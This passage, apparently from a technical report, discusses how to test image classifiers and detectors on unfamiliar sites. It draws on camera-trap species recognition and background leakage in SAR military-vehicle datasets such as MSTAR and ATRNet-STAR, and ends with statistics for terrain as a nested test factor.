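Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, tested nine such models on the same 20-camera data, though for a different purpose. All nine scored 3.5 to 11.7 percentage points lower on pictures from the "new" sites than on those from the "training" sites. CLIP, for example, got 39.1 per cent right at the training sites and 34.7 per cent at the new ones. Familiarity with the sites can't explain this, so the new sites must have had harder pictures or more of the difficult species.

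This weakens the 2018 experiment's conclusion about crops. The 11-point gap on crops is within the range of gaps for the nine models, so part of it is probably due to the choice of sites. The 22-point gap on whole images is well outside that range, so unfamiliar places probably caused much of it. The nine models make far more errors overall than Beery and colleagues' classifier, so one can't subtract their gaps from its gap.

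In the 2026 study, Santamaria and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the effect of changing continents. They trained models on pictures from the Serengeti in Africa and tested them on the American ones. CLIP with an adapter, a small set of extra trainable layers, got 84.8 per cent right on African test pictures and 16.2 per cent at the nine new American sites. The change of place isn't the only reason for the drop. The African data have 46 classes and the American data 16, with different animals among them, so the model had to name species it had never trained on by matching pictures to text. Training on the African pictures also made CLIP less accurate at the American sites, where it got 34.7 per cent right without the adapter.

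Their own model, WildIng, tries to use descriptions that hold in any country. ChatGPT writes short descriptions of each species, and the program averages their numerical representations into one vector per species. For each crop, it makes one vector from the picture itself. It makes another from a description of the picture written by LLaVA, a vision-language model. If $W$ is the similarity between the picture and a species, and $Q$ the similarity between LLaVA's description and that species, the score is

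$$S = \alpha W + (1-\alpha)\,Q$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the species with the highest score wins. After training in Africa, WildIng got 50.1 per cent right at the American "training" sites and 40.0 per cent at the "new" ones. The model it builds on, Long-CLIP, had reached 42.4 and 37.6 per cent with no African training at all, so the gain at the nine new sites is small. The method also depends heavily on who writes the descriptions. With species descriptions from three other language models, accuracy at those sites was only 20 to 23 per cent.

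Training on the American pictures themselves helps far more. In the same study, WildCLIP, an earlier version of CLIP adapted to wildlife, reached 91.7 per cent at the training sites and 84.5 per cent at the new ones, so its error was 1.9 times as high at the new sites. That ratio is somewhat better than the 2018 crop classifier's, although the two studies filtered the pictures differently.

The iWildCam test in *WILDS* uses many more places, with over 200 cameras for training and different cameras for testing. It covers 182 species and scores models by macro F1. The F1 score for a species combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro F1 is the plain average over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. A model that ignores rare species can therefore score badly despite high overall accuracy. This matters when the rare species are endangered, or when the rare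 target is the most dangerous one.

### One camera over time

A site the model has seen can also change over time. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamTrap, a benchmark of 546 camera traps, each with at least six months of pictures. Each camera's record is divided into periods of about 30 days. A model may train on everything up to the end of one period and is tested on pictures from the next.

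The study first tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on biological images, on crops of the animals with a wide margin of background. Without training on images from these cameras, its accuracy averaged over species was above 90 per cent at 161 cameras and between 50 and 80 per cent at 162 others. An average over all cameras would have hidden this spread.

The researchers chose 20 cameras to cover that range and trained the model further in the ordinary way on each camera's past pictures. This made it worse at every camera, and the average fell from 75.8 to 53.2 per cent.

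Change over time was only part of the reason. When the researchers trained on pictures from all the periods together, the model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. The two most common species make up about 71 per cent of the pictures at an average camera, so ordinary training biases the model towards those two. Correcting the loss function for species counts, and training a small number of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged, raised the average for the 20 cameras to 82.2 per cent. The same method with training pictures from every period reached 90.4 per cent. The researchers attribute most of this gap to change over time, though the better result also came from more training pictures.

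They measured part of the change directly. If $a_s$ is the share of a camera's pictures that show species $s$ in one period, and $b_s$ is its share in the next, the shift between the two periods is

$$\sum_{s}\,|b_s-a_s|$$

The score for the camera is the average of these shifts over all its pairs of neighbouring periods.

If a camera's pictures are 80 per cent foxes and 20 per cent deer in one month, and half foxes and half deer in the next, the shift between the two months is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. A value of 0 means the mix of species did not change, and 2 means the two months had no species in common. Two cameras in the study had values of 0.77 and 0.12. This measure covers only the animals, but the vegetation, light and weather changed too.

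Across cameras, the model's average confidence was moderately correlated with its accuracy, but many cameras departed from the pattern, so confidence alone does not reliably show where the model will fail. Testers need labeled pictures from the new place or season to find out how well the model does there. They should also record the date of every run, because a result from "woodland, site 3" in June may not apply in December.

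### Finding the animal first, then naming it

Current practice with camera traps follows from these results. One model finds the animal, a program crops it out, and a second model names the species from the crop. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) describes an early version that uses one general animal detector and a separate classifier for each project. The developers report that the detector did very well on snowy pictures from Idaho despite never having trained on camera-trap pictures with snow, but they give no figures. Later versions of the detector, called MegaDetector, have trained on millions of images from many projects. Biologists use them widely because finding an animal seems to transfer to new places better than identifying its species.

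In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) compared four models on 31,131 pictures from collections in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. He had not trained his own models on any images from these collections. DeepFaune-SSA runs MegaDetector and then a classifier for 33 African animals. SpeciesNet also runs MegaDetector first, but its classifier is global and has more than 2,000 labels. The other two models are one-stage YOLO detectors.

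| Model | Found an animal | Named the right species |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x | 75.5% | 54.7% |

When the one-stage detectors failed, they usually detected nothing. SpeciesNet nearly always found the animal but often gave it a broad label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these labels as wrong because a ranger who wants an alert about buffalo would not get one. When SpeciesNet named a species, it was right 93.6 per cent of the time.

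Fergus attributes the difference between DeepFaune-SSA and the one-stage detectors to the two-stage design, reasoning that all three were trained on the same regional data. But the MegaDetector stage had also been trained on millions of images that the one-stage detectors never saw, and the classifier started from a large pre-trained model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the extra data. The result still matters to a buyer choosing between finished systems, but an independent test would be useful because Fergus developed DeepFaune-SSA and both YOLO models.

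When one model finds the animals and another classifies them, an animal that the first misses never reaches the second. On the 20-camera data, Vyskočil and Picek got an accuracy of about 50 per cent when they treated every picture in which MegaDetector found nothing as empty, and 67 to 68 per cent when they passed those pictures to a second classifier that looks at the whole picture. The detector had clearly missed many animals. Anyone testing a two-stage vehicle detector should count the misses of each stage separately, since retraining the classifier can't recover a tank that the first stage never boxed.

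### Holding out whole sites

A site-held-out test compares a model's results at places that supplied training images with its results at places that supplied none. The tester first needs a list of the training sites from the developer to know which sites are new. Developers don't always know where every picture came from, so it is also worth searching the test set for copies of training images. Fergus checked the test and training files for exact matches, then searched for near-duplicates and found 7,042 candidates, all of which proved to be different pictures.

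Sites should be large enough that no two share the same scenery. Two sensor positions 100 metres apart on the edge of the same wood have the same trees, soil and light, so they should count as one site. The tester then runs the same vehicles past the same sensor at training sites and new sites, in the same season. At the training sites, the tester uses only days that supplied no training images. The sensor should also record both kinds of site with no vehicle present. Fergus's test used only pictures labelled as containing an animal, so it can't show how often the models would raise false alarms on empty scenes.

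The results should give the numbers of missed vehicles and false alarms at each site. Pictures from one site resemble each other, so an error margin that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Fergus dealt with this by drawing whole camera sites at random, with repeats, until he had as many as in the original set, then recalculating the accuracy. He did this 1,000 times and used the middle 95 per cent of the results as the margin. One of his three collections had no site labels, so there he resampled sequences instead. The number of sites a test needs depends on how much the results vary between sites.

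To separate unfamiliar sites from hard ones, a developer can train two versions of the detector on different groups of sites and test each version on both groups. In an invented example, version A trains on group 1 and detects 90 per cent of the vehicles there and 70 per cent in group 2. Version B trains on group 2 and detects 80 per cent there and 75 per cent in group 1. Version A's detection rate is 20 points lower at the sites it hasn't seen. But the version trained on a group does better there than the other version, by 15 points in group 1 and 10 in group 2, so unfamiliarity accounts for about 12.5 of the 20 points. The rest arises because group 2 is harder. A tester who receives only one finished detector can't make this comparison, but can run another detector that was trained on neither group and see whether it also does worse at the new sites.

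The same procedure works for radar images, where a new scene changes the echoes from the ground around the vehicle.

### How a site-held-out test goes wrong

The most common mistake is to split pictures at random, which puts frames from one sequence on both sides of the split. If each sequence has three frames and a random 80 per cent of all frames go to training, 96 per cent of test frames have another frame from the same sequence in the training set, showing the same animal a second earlier or later. The model can then score well by remembering the training frames. Beery and colleagues kept each sequence together when they divided training from validation images. Jeon and colleagues did the same in StreamTrap, but at a few cameras this put mostly daytime pictures on one side of the split and mostly night ones on the other. At six cameras, the trained model did more than 10 points worse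 than the original model. After grouping the sequences, a tester should check that day and night pictures are balanced across the split.

Sequences also cause labelling errors. Biologists often give one species label to a whole burst, although, as *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) points out, the animal may appear in only one or two frames. If a tester labels a whole pass "tank", the frames after the tank has driven out of view will count as misses.

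Another mistake is to choose the model by its results at the new sites. Training produces many versions of a network, and developers also try different designs and thresholds. Suppose 20 versions would all find 70 per cent of vehicles at new sites in the long run, and chance moves each measured result by about 3 points. The best of the 20 will then score about 75 or 76 per cent, but it will still find only about 70 per cent in use. Beery and colleagues avoided this by using a separate new site, not the nine test sites, to decide when to stop training. Vyskočil and Picek picked their three best designs partly by accuracy at the single new camera and then reported results on the same pictures, so their figures for that camera are probably a little too high.

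Choosing a design by its results at the training sites isn't safe either. Among the nine designs that Vyskočil and Picek compared on whole images, the one with the highest accuracy at the training sites (86.8 per cent) had the lowest at the new camera (35.8 per cent). The most accurate design at the new camera (60.4 per cent) was among the weaker ones at the training sites. A single camera is weak evidence for ranking the designs, but the result shows why the developer needs at least a few new sites for validation and the tester needs others that the developer has never used.

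The mix of targets can also differ between the two groups of sites, as it did between the two minefields in the sonar test. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of tanks and 70 per cent of trucks wherever they are. If 80 per cent of the vehicles at the training sites are tanks, but only 40 per cent at the new sites are, the detector will find 90 per cent of all vehicles at the training sites and 80 per cent at the new ones, even though the place makes no difference. Beery and colleagues checked for this and found that the overall mix of species was similar in their two groups, though single cameras differed a lot. Where the mixes differ, the tester can calculate the rate for each type and average these rates using the same weights for both groups.

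Weighting can't help if a type appears at only one group of sites. In the move from Africa to America, many of the animals changed along with the place, so nobody can tell from the results how much of the drop each change caused. A tester who takes trucks to the old range and tanks to the new one will have the same problem.

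## Removing the target from the picture: vehicle recognition in radar images

Collecting pictures at new sites takes time and money, but a developer can run a cheaper check on existing pictures. The developer blanks out the vehicle in every picture, trains a classifier on what is left, and counts how often it gives the right label. If it beats chance by a wide margin, the surroundings must contain information about the label. Radar researchers have known for two decades that this is true of their standard set of military vehicle pictures.

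### Ten military vehicles on grass

Synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, makes images with radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud. A radar on an aircraft, drone or satellite sends out pulses and combines the echoes from many points along its path, which gives much finer detail than its small antenna could capture from one position. Each pixel shows how strongly a patch of ground reflected the pulses. A tank appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam did not reach. Echoes from the grass, trees and buildings around it are called clutter. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes such images as sometimes noisy, low in resolution and distorted, so that only an experienced eye can see subtle differences between them.

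MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is the best-known set of these pictures. Sandia National Laboratories recorded it in the 1990s with funding from two US defence research agencies. The usual version has ten vehicles, including the T-72 tank, the BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier, the ZIL-131 truck and a bulldozer. Each picture, called a chip, is 128 pixels square with one vehicle in the middle. In the standard test, a classifier trains on chips taken at a depression angle (the radar's viewing angle below the horizontal) of 17° and is tested on chips taken at 15°. Networks now score about 99 per cent. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on recognising targets in SAR images still use MSTAR.

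In the standard test, very little differs between the training and test images except the angle. The same individual vehicles appear in both sets, and Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, note that all the images of one vehicle type often have the same background. The ground is always flat grassland, but taller, thinner or wetter grass reflects radar differently. A network can therefore learn to recognize a T-72 by the grass around it and still classify the test images correctly.

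Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, credits Schumacher and colleagues with discovering, in papers from 2004 and 2005, that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on MSTAR clutter alone, without vehicles or shadows, and it still got over 40 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), lists the link between vehicle and background as one of MSTAR's major flaws.

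*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, by Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, also hid parts of the picture from a network trained on whole chips. Peng and colleagues quote the results, in which accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent without the clutter and to 27 per cent without the vehicle. Some of each drop may come from the blanking itself, because the network had never trained on pictures with parts missing. In a 2018 study by Heiligers and Huizing, the network relied on clutter for six of the ten classes, yet reached 97.2 per cent on the vehicle alone. So the vehicle is enough to identify the class, but a network given the whole chip may also use the clutter.

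In contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reports that its network classified MSTAR vehicles using only information in the target. Heiligers and Huizing also used one of its methods, Grad-CAM, which maps the pixels that influenced an answer. These maps may differ between networks. Blanking out the vehicle and counting the correct answers is a more direct test.

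### Sharing out the credit

Belloni and colleagues found losses of 65 and 71 points. These add up to 136, more than the 98 points the network had to lose, so they can't be the shares of the score that the clutter and the vehicle contribute. The regions interact, and the effect of hiding one depends on what else is visible.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, dealt with this by using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the target, the shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct class. Start with all three regions hidden, uncover them one at a time, and note how much the score rises when the clutter appears. The rise depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all six possible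 orders. If $v$ is the score with only the listed regions visible, and $T$, $H$ and $C$ stand for target, shadow and clutter, the clutter's value is

$$\phi_C=\tfrac13\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(TC)-v(T)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(HC)-v(H)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(THC)-v(TH)\big]$$

Suppose the score is 0 with everything hidden and 10 with everything visible. Clutter raises it by 3 when it is revealed first, and by 4 when it is revealed after the target, the shadow or both. The clutter's value is 1 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1.33, or about 3.7, which is 37 per cent of the total rise. The values for the target, shadow and clutter always add up to the total rise, whereas the losses from hiding one region at a time may not.

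In the eight networks that Li and colleagues tested on MSTAR, the clutter's share ranged from 27 to 50 per cent, and in four of them it was larger than the target's. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, had the highest test accuracy (98.2 per cent) and the largest clutter share, so someone choosing between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that relied most on clutter.

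Li and colleagues then looked for what in the clutter gives the class away. One cue is the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target with that of the ground around it:

$$\text{SCR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean target pixel}}{\text{mean clutter pixel}}$$

A target four times as bright as the clutter around it has a signal-to-clutter ratio of 12 decibels. In MSTAR, each class's ratio is similar in the training and test sets. Li and colleagues brightened or dimmed the clutter in the training chips so that the ratio fell at random between 11 and 14 decibels for every class. The clutter then contributed less to the networks' decisions, so the ratio was one of the cues they had used. Networks with many weights still used the clutter. Rescaling leaves the clutter's pattern intact, so Li and colleagues conclude that these networks had learned its texture. This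 is the same bias toward local pattern that cue-conflict tests measure in photographs, except that the pattern lies outside the object.

The shares are approximate. The researchers hid a region by filling it with faint noise, and a different filling could give different shares. The outlines of target and shadow came from 3D models of the vehicles and did not always match the image.

### Shaya's four inputs

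MSTAR is a single, old data set, and its weakness might not appear in a newer one. Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle (cars, buses, trucks and a few special vehicles) in five scenes (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil), at downward angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya found that this total counts each picture twice, in two coordinate systems, and used the 97,375 separate image chips.

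Shaya's study is a single-author preprint from November 2026, with public code. Each figure is the average of three training runs of a ConvNeXt-Small network that had first trained on ImageNet photographs. A square of fixed size sits on the vehicle, and the network trains and tests on one of four inputs:

- the full chip
- the background only, with the square set to black
- the target only, with everything outside the square set to black
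- the mask position only, a plain map of where the square was, with no radar image at all

The last input is a check on whether the position of the square itself reveals the class, since vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always in the middle of the chip. The square is the same size for every vehicle, because a square fitted to each vehicle would show whether it was a car or a bus. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of each chip using only its visible pixels, so that the hidden part could not affect the brightness of the rest.

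The table gives the percentage of test chips that the network labelled correctly.

| Test | Full | Background only | Target only | Mask position only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | not needed | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | 96.8 | 75.6 | 94.7 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

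In the MSTAR background test, a black square 96 pixels wide covered the middle of each chip and left a frame 16 pixels wide. An MSTAR vehicle is roughly 40 pixels across, so the frame is well clear of it. The network still classified the vehicle correctly in 73.3 per cent of chips. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch reached 61.8 per cent on the same frames, so the result doesn't depend on a large pre-trained model.

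On ATRNet-STAR, recognition accuracy from the background alone was 63.3 per cent, 25 times the chance level, even though the data came from five scenes instead of one kind of field. More scenes don't help if each vehicle stands in only a few places within each scene. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they seldom moved the vehicles because of the time and cost.

The random split probably made this worse. The radar recorded each view in four polarizations (combinations of the directions in which the waves vibrate when sent and received), which produced four pictures of the same vehicle on the same ground. If a random 70 per cent of the chips go to training, the chance that all three of a test chip's companions are left out is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, so about 97 per cent of test chips would have a near-copy in the training set. The same thing happens when frames from one camera-trap sequence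 are split at random. Some of the 63.3 per cent may therefore come from memorizing particular spots rather than learning which vehicles tend to stand on which terrain.

High background-only accuracy shows how much information the surroundings contain. It doesn't prove that a network trained on full chips uses that information, because the background-only network had nothing else to learn from. Finding out requires testing the full-chip network on images in which the background changes.

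### Where the other 66 points went

ATRNet-STAR has an official test in which networks are trained on the two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested on the city, the factory and the woodland. Accuracy on full chips fell from 96.8 per cent on held-out chips from the training scenes to 22.8 per cent on the new scenes. A network given only the square around the vehicle reached 30.8 per cent on the new scenes, so the background had been lowering accuracy. Liu and colleagues had suspected this, and Shaya presents the 8-point gain as a direct measurement of the effect.

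The gain from hiding the background appears in all three new scenes (8.6 points in the factory, 8.0 in the city and 3.9 in the woodland). But the full-chip network lost 74 points, and hiding the background recovered only 8 of them, about a ninth. The target-only network, which was given only the pixels inside the square, also fell by 64 points, from 94.7 to 30.8, so most of the loss must have other causes. Nobody has tested which, but the published details of the data suggest several.

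One possible explanation is that the square still contains a lot of ground. It is 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, so about two thirds of a typical square is not vehicle. The network could have learned the sandstone next to the wheels. The best result in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues was only 33.6 per cent, from HDANet, a network that also learns to separate vehicle from ground during training. This suggests that clutter inside the square isn't the main cause, but HDANet differs from ConvNeXt in other ways too. Repeating the target-only test with smaller squares would settle the question, since accuracy in the new scenes should rise as the ground disappears if the ground is the cause.

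The vehicle's own echoes may also change. In the factory, buildings and roadside trees can cast a radar shadow over a vehicle and weaken its echo. In the woodland, trees cause layover. The radar places each echo by how long it takes to return. A treetop is closer to the radar than the foot of the tree, so it appears shifted towards the radar and can overlap a vehicle parked there. Liu and colleagues show one car that looks clearly different from scene to scene, even from the same angle. Cropping can't undo these changes. Obstacles seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the three scenes obstruct the view in different ways and accuracy was similar in all of them (20 to 24 per cent on full chips).

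The training set is also unbalanced. All 40 types appear on sandstone (15,360 chips), but only 11 also appear on bare soil (4,224 chips). Those 11 types therefore have on average twice as many training chips as the other 29, and the network may have learned to associate bare soil with them.

In another of Shaya's experiments, the network trained on all 40 types at a depression angle of 15° but on only 30 of them at 60°. When shown the other ten types at 60°, it got 9.0 per cent right. The figure had been 22.4 per cent when training included no types at 60°. The network had apparently learned that a picture at 60° must show one of the 30 types it had trained on at that angle, and it gave one of those labels to 89.5 per cent of the chips. Scene could have the same effect as angle, which is one reason for a tester to record every vehicle type in every terrain. One could check for this by counting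 how often the wrong answers in the new scenes name one of the 11 types.

The starting figure of 96.8 per cent may also be too high. Shaya held out a tenth of the training chips to measure it, and if those were drawn at random, most have near-copies among the chips used for training. A fairer baseline would use the same scenes but different parking spots. It might be a good deal lower, which would make the drop smaller.

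An easy experiment with the existing data would separate some of these causes. Researchers could train a model on images of the 11 vehicle types on sandstone and test it on images of the same types on bare soil, where no trees or buildings are in the way. If accuracy still fell sharply, obstacles could not be the reason.

The test is also harder than most military uses would be, because 13 of the 40 types are cars and confusing two small cars counts as a full error. The results also depend on the training recipe. In the woodland, a ConvNeXt scored 4.2 per cent in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues and 20.0 per cent in Shaya's runs.

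Liu and colleagues also trained detectors on the same data. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision, at an overlap of 0.5, was 88.3 on the random split and 35.5 on the new scenes. YOLOv10's fell from 91.7 to 21.5. These scores combine missed vehicles with wrong labels among 40 types, so they don't measure how often the detectors failed to find the vehicle. That rate matters because a detector that finds a truck but gives it the wrong type is still useful as a warning.

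### A model trained on radar

Shaya's ConvNeXt had first trained on photographs, which may have put it at a disadvantage, since fur and grass in a photograph look nothing like speckle. One remedy is to start from radar images instead. *SARATR-X* (2024) describes a foundation model, a large network that learns from a big unlabelled collection before being adapted to a task. It trained on about 180,000 SAR images by masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden patches.

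On full chips, SARATR-X did about as well as ConvNeXt. Both scored 99.1 per cent on MSTAR, and on ATRNet-STAR's random split SARATR-X scored 91.3 against ConvNeXt's 90.8. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X did better in every run, scoring 79.2 per cent against 73.3 on MSTAR and 67.5 against 63.3 on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya takes this to mean that SARATR-X relies more on the background, and suggests that learning to fill in hidden patches of terrain may teach a network a lot about terrain. That explanation is untested. SARATR-X can get more from the background alone than ConvNeXt can, so it probably also relies on the background more when the vehicle is present, but the experiment didn't measure that.

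In the new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent on full chips and 26.1 on the target only, below ConvNeXt in both cases. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order on full chips (19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 for ConvNeXt), so the ranking is not reliable. Pre-training on radar images did not solve the problem in either study. When Liu and colleagues used SARATR-X as a detector, it had the highest score of their six detectors on the random split (95.5) and the lowest in the new scenes (20.4).

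### Repairs, and how well they have done

Cutting the vehicle out of its background is the most direct fix, and Heiligers and Huizing found that it reduces accuracy only slightly on MSTAR. Peng and colleagues object that the precise outlines come from a 3D model of the vehicle, and a user can't pick the right model before knowing what the vehicle is. Cutting out a plain square avoids this problem because it needs only the vehicle's position, which a detector supplies. Shaya's square raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8 per cent, close to the best result in the official benchmark, without changing the network. *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (2025) proposes a network that learns to separate vehicle from clutter without outlines, and reports state-of-the-art results on both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR.

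Clutter swapping keeps the background but makes it useless as a cue. Peng and colleagues took six networks and replaced the clutter around the MSTAR test vehicles with real clutter from elsewhere in the same collection. Accuracy fell by 48 to 73 points. They then retrained the networks on pairs of chips, one original and one with its clutter replaced by random noise or left blank. The loss function penalised wrong labels on both chips and differences between the two chips' features. After this, swapping in real clutter lowered accuracy by at most 4.8 points, although the networks had never trained on swapped real clutter. The clutter's Shapley share fell from between 24 and 44 per cent to under 10 per cent.

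This is the best evidence for any of the repairs, but the test was easier than a real change of scene. The vehicle's echoes did not change, no trees covered the vehicle, no building stood beside it, and the new clutter came from the same radar. The repair was also less complete when the researchers kept the original clutter but made it 3 decibels brighter, and the three networks designed for photographs still lost 17 to 22 points.

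Anyone who swaps clutter should use separate backgrounds for training and testing. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* divided 175 clutter chips into two pools, one for training and one for testing. The chips came from six categories, including roads, trees, parking lots and grass.

Causal regularization starts from a causal diagram in which the background influences the network's answer but has nothing to do with the vehicle. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network that takes the chip as input and produces a weight for each feature of the first. The weights are meant to strengthen the features that describe the vehicle and weaken the rest. On MSTAR's standard test, accuracy rose from 92.8 to 98.6 per cent for one network, and by 0.9 to 4.2 points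 for three others. It also rose on other versions of the T-72 and at a steeper depression angle.

None of these tests moved the vehicles to new ground, so the gains don't show that the network ignores the background. The loss function for the second network also rewards only correct labels. Because the grass in MSTAR helps to predict the label, training doesn't discourage the second network from amplifying the features that describe the grass. Running the finished model on swapped clutter would show whether it does.

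### Running the control

A developer can run Shaya's control on any labelled set of vehicle pictures, optical or radar, without recording new ones. The developer puts a square of one size over every vehicle, large enough for the biggest type, and trains the same network with the same settings on full, background-only and target-only versions of the pictures. This takes two extra training runs per data set, or three with the mask-position check. A tester who receives a finished model can ask for the results along with the list of training sites.

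A low score on backgrounds alone is easier to interpret than a high one. Suppose a classifier for four equally common vehicle types scores 95 per cent on full pictures and 28 per cent on backgrounds alone. With 400 independent test pictures, the margin of error on the 28 is about 4 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance, and the background can't account for the 95. If the classifier scores 80 per cent on backgrounds alone, it may or may not be using the background in full pictures, and the tester needs to swap backgrounds or test at a new site to find out. Chance is higher when one type is more common than the others. For example, if 60 per cent of the pictures show tanks, a model that always answers "tank" scores 60 per cent.

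At low depression angles, part of a vehicle's shadow may fall outside the square and remain in the "background" picture. *Integrating Target and Shadow Features for SAR Target Recognition* points out that the shadow shows the vehicle's contour and changes with the depression angle. On flat ground, its length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of that angle, so a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow of 9 metres at 15° and 1.4 metres at 60°. Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0 per cent on MSTAR from shadows alone, so any shadow left in the picture could matter a great deal. On MSTAR it probably didn't, because Shaya's background-only accuracy hardly changed when the square grew from 64 pixels (74.9 per cent) to 96 (73.3), which would have covered much more of the shadow. Trying several square sizes is sensible for any data set.

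As with camera-trap sequences, the developer should keep all the pictures from one pass, or better, from one parking spot, on the same side of the train-test split. If the background-only score then drops towards chance, the earlier score came mostly from memorized parking spots.

Blanking can also be used on a finished detector, without retraining, though it then measures something different. The tester covers each vehicle with a patch of ground from the same picture, since a black square would be unlike anything in the training data. The tester then counts the boxes the detector still reports there at the threshold the users will set. Each box is a false alarm caused by the surroundings or by the patch. To find how many come from the patch, the tester covers an equal number of empty places in the same scenes with similar patches.

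## Terrain as a test factor

Background swaps, camera traps and radar scenes all show how a model performs in particular places, but a test plan for a military detector usually records only the type of terrain, with levels such as "woodland" and "desert". How informative a detection rate for "woodland" is depends on which woods the tester used, how many there were, and whether the developer had already trained the detector on them.

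### What the label leaves out

Two runs with the same truck and sensor can both be labelled "woodland" and still differ in site, season, ground texture and nearby objects. One might be in a pine plantation in June, with straight trunks, deep shade and a floor of brown needles. The other might be in an oak wood in January, with bare branches, patchy snow and a forestry tractor beside a stack of logs. Each of these four factors has affected results in earlier experiments. For example, radar networks learned to use the grass around the MSTAR vehicles.

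The label also doesn't record whether the developer trained on scenes like these, which is not a property of the wood. One company's training data may include scenes like the pine plantation while another's doesn't, and the plantation stops being new to a detector once its developer retrains on images from the test.

The practical course is to record these features at each site and sample many sites, rather than make every feature a factor. DOT&E training material says a good factor is one the tester can control at reasonable cost. A crew can set altitude or speed as it likes, but it can't vary a site's trees separately from the litter beneath them, or put snow on the ground in June. The same material calls it a myth that adding factors makes a test grow exponentially, because modern designs can study many factors efficiently, but this helps only with factors that testers can control.

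DOT&E also prefers factors with numerical values, such as an altitude of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 feet instead of "low", "medium" and "high". For a wood, the numbers could be the share of sky that the canopy covers, the distance between trunks, the depth of snow, and the number of vehicle-sized objects in view. An analyst could then check whether sites with more canopy cover have more misses. With six sites, the analyst can examine at most one or two of these numbers, because a linear formula with five of them can fit six results perfectly whatever the cause.

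### Sites nest within terrain levels

Two factors cross when every level of one can occur with every level of the other. Tanks and trucks can both drive through any site, so target type and site cross. Site and terrain don't cross, because a woodland site can't also be a desert site. Statisticians say that sites nest within terrain levels.

A difference between two terrains is therefore always a difference between two sets of sites as well. The detection rate at site $j$ of terrain $i$ is

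$$p_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + s_{j(i)}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall rate, $\tau_i$ is the effect of the terrain, and $s_{j(i)}$ is how far this site departs from the average for its terrain. Suppose a detector finds 85 per cent of vehicles at one woodland site and 70 per cent at one desert site. The test has measured $\tau + s$ for each terrain, and no number of extra images from the same two places can separate the two terms. It is an easy mistake to make when each test range has only one kind of terrain.

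With several sites per terrain, the tester can see how much woodland sites differ from one another and judge whether the gap between woodland and desert is larger than that variation would produce by chance.

### Twelve hundred images that count as 41

Suppose a tester collects 200 images at each of six woodland sites, with one vehicle in every image. The detector finds 188, 184, 176, 164, 136 and 112 of the vehicles. That is 960 out of 1,200, a rate of 0.80. The site rates run from 0.94 down to 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.15. (The numbers are invented, but a spread of this order is plausible given how much accuracy varied between camera traps.)

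If the 1,200 images were independent, the standard error of the rate would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1200}} \approx 0.012$$

They are not independent, because images from one wood tend to succeed or fail together. A miss at one of the six sites makes it more likely that the site is a hard one, and so that the next image from it will be a miss too. The within-site correlation measures this tendency:

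$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{0.15^2}{0.16} \approx 0.14$$

The numerator is the variance in detection rate between sites. In this model, two images from the same site share only that site's detection rate, so this variance is also the covariance of their results. The denominator is the variance of a single hit or miss drawn from the whole pool.

In an average over $m$ images from one site, each image contributes its own variance plus its covariance with the $m-1$ others. The variance is therefore larger than it would be for independent images by a factor known as the design effect:

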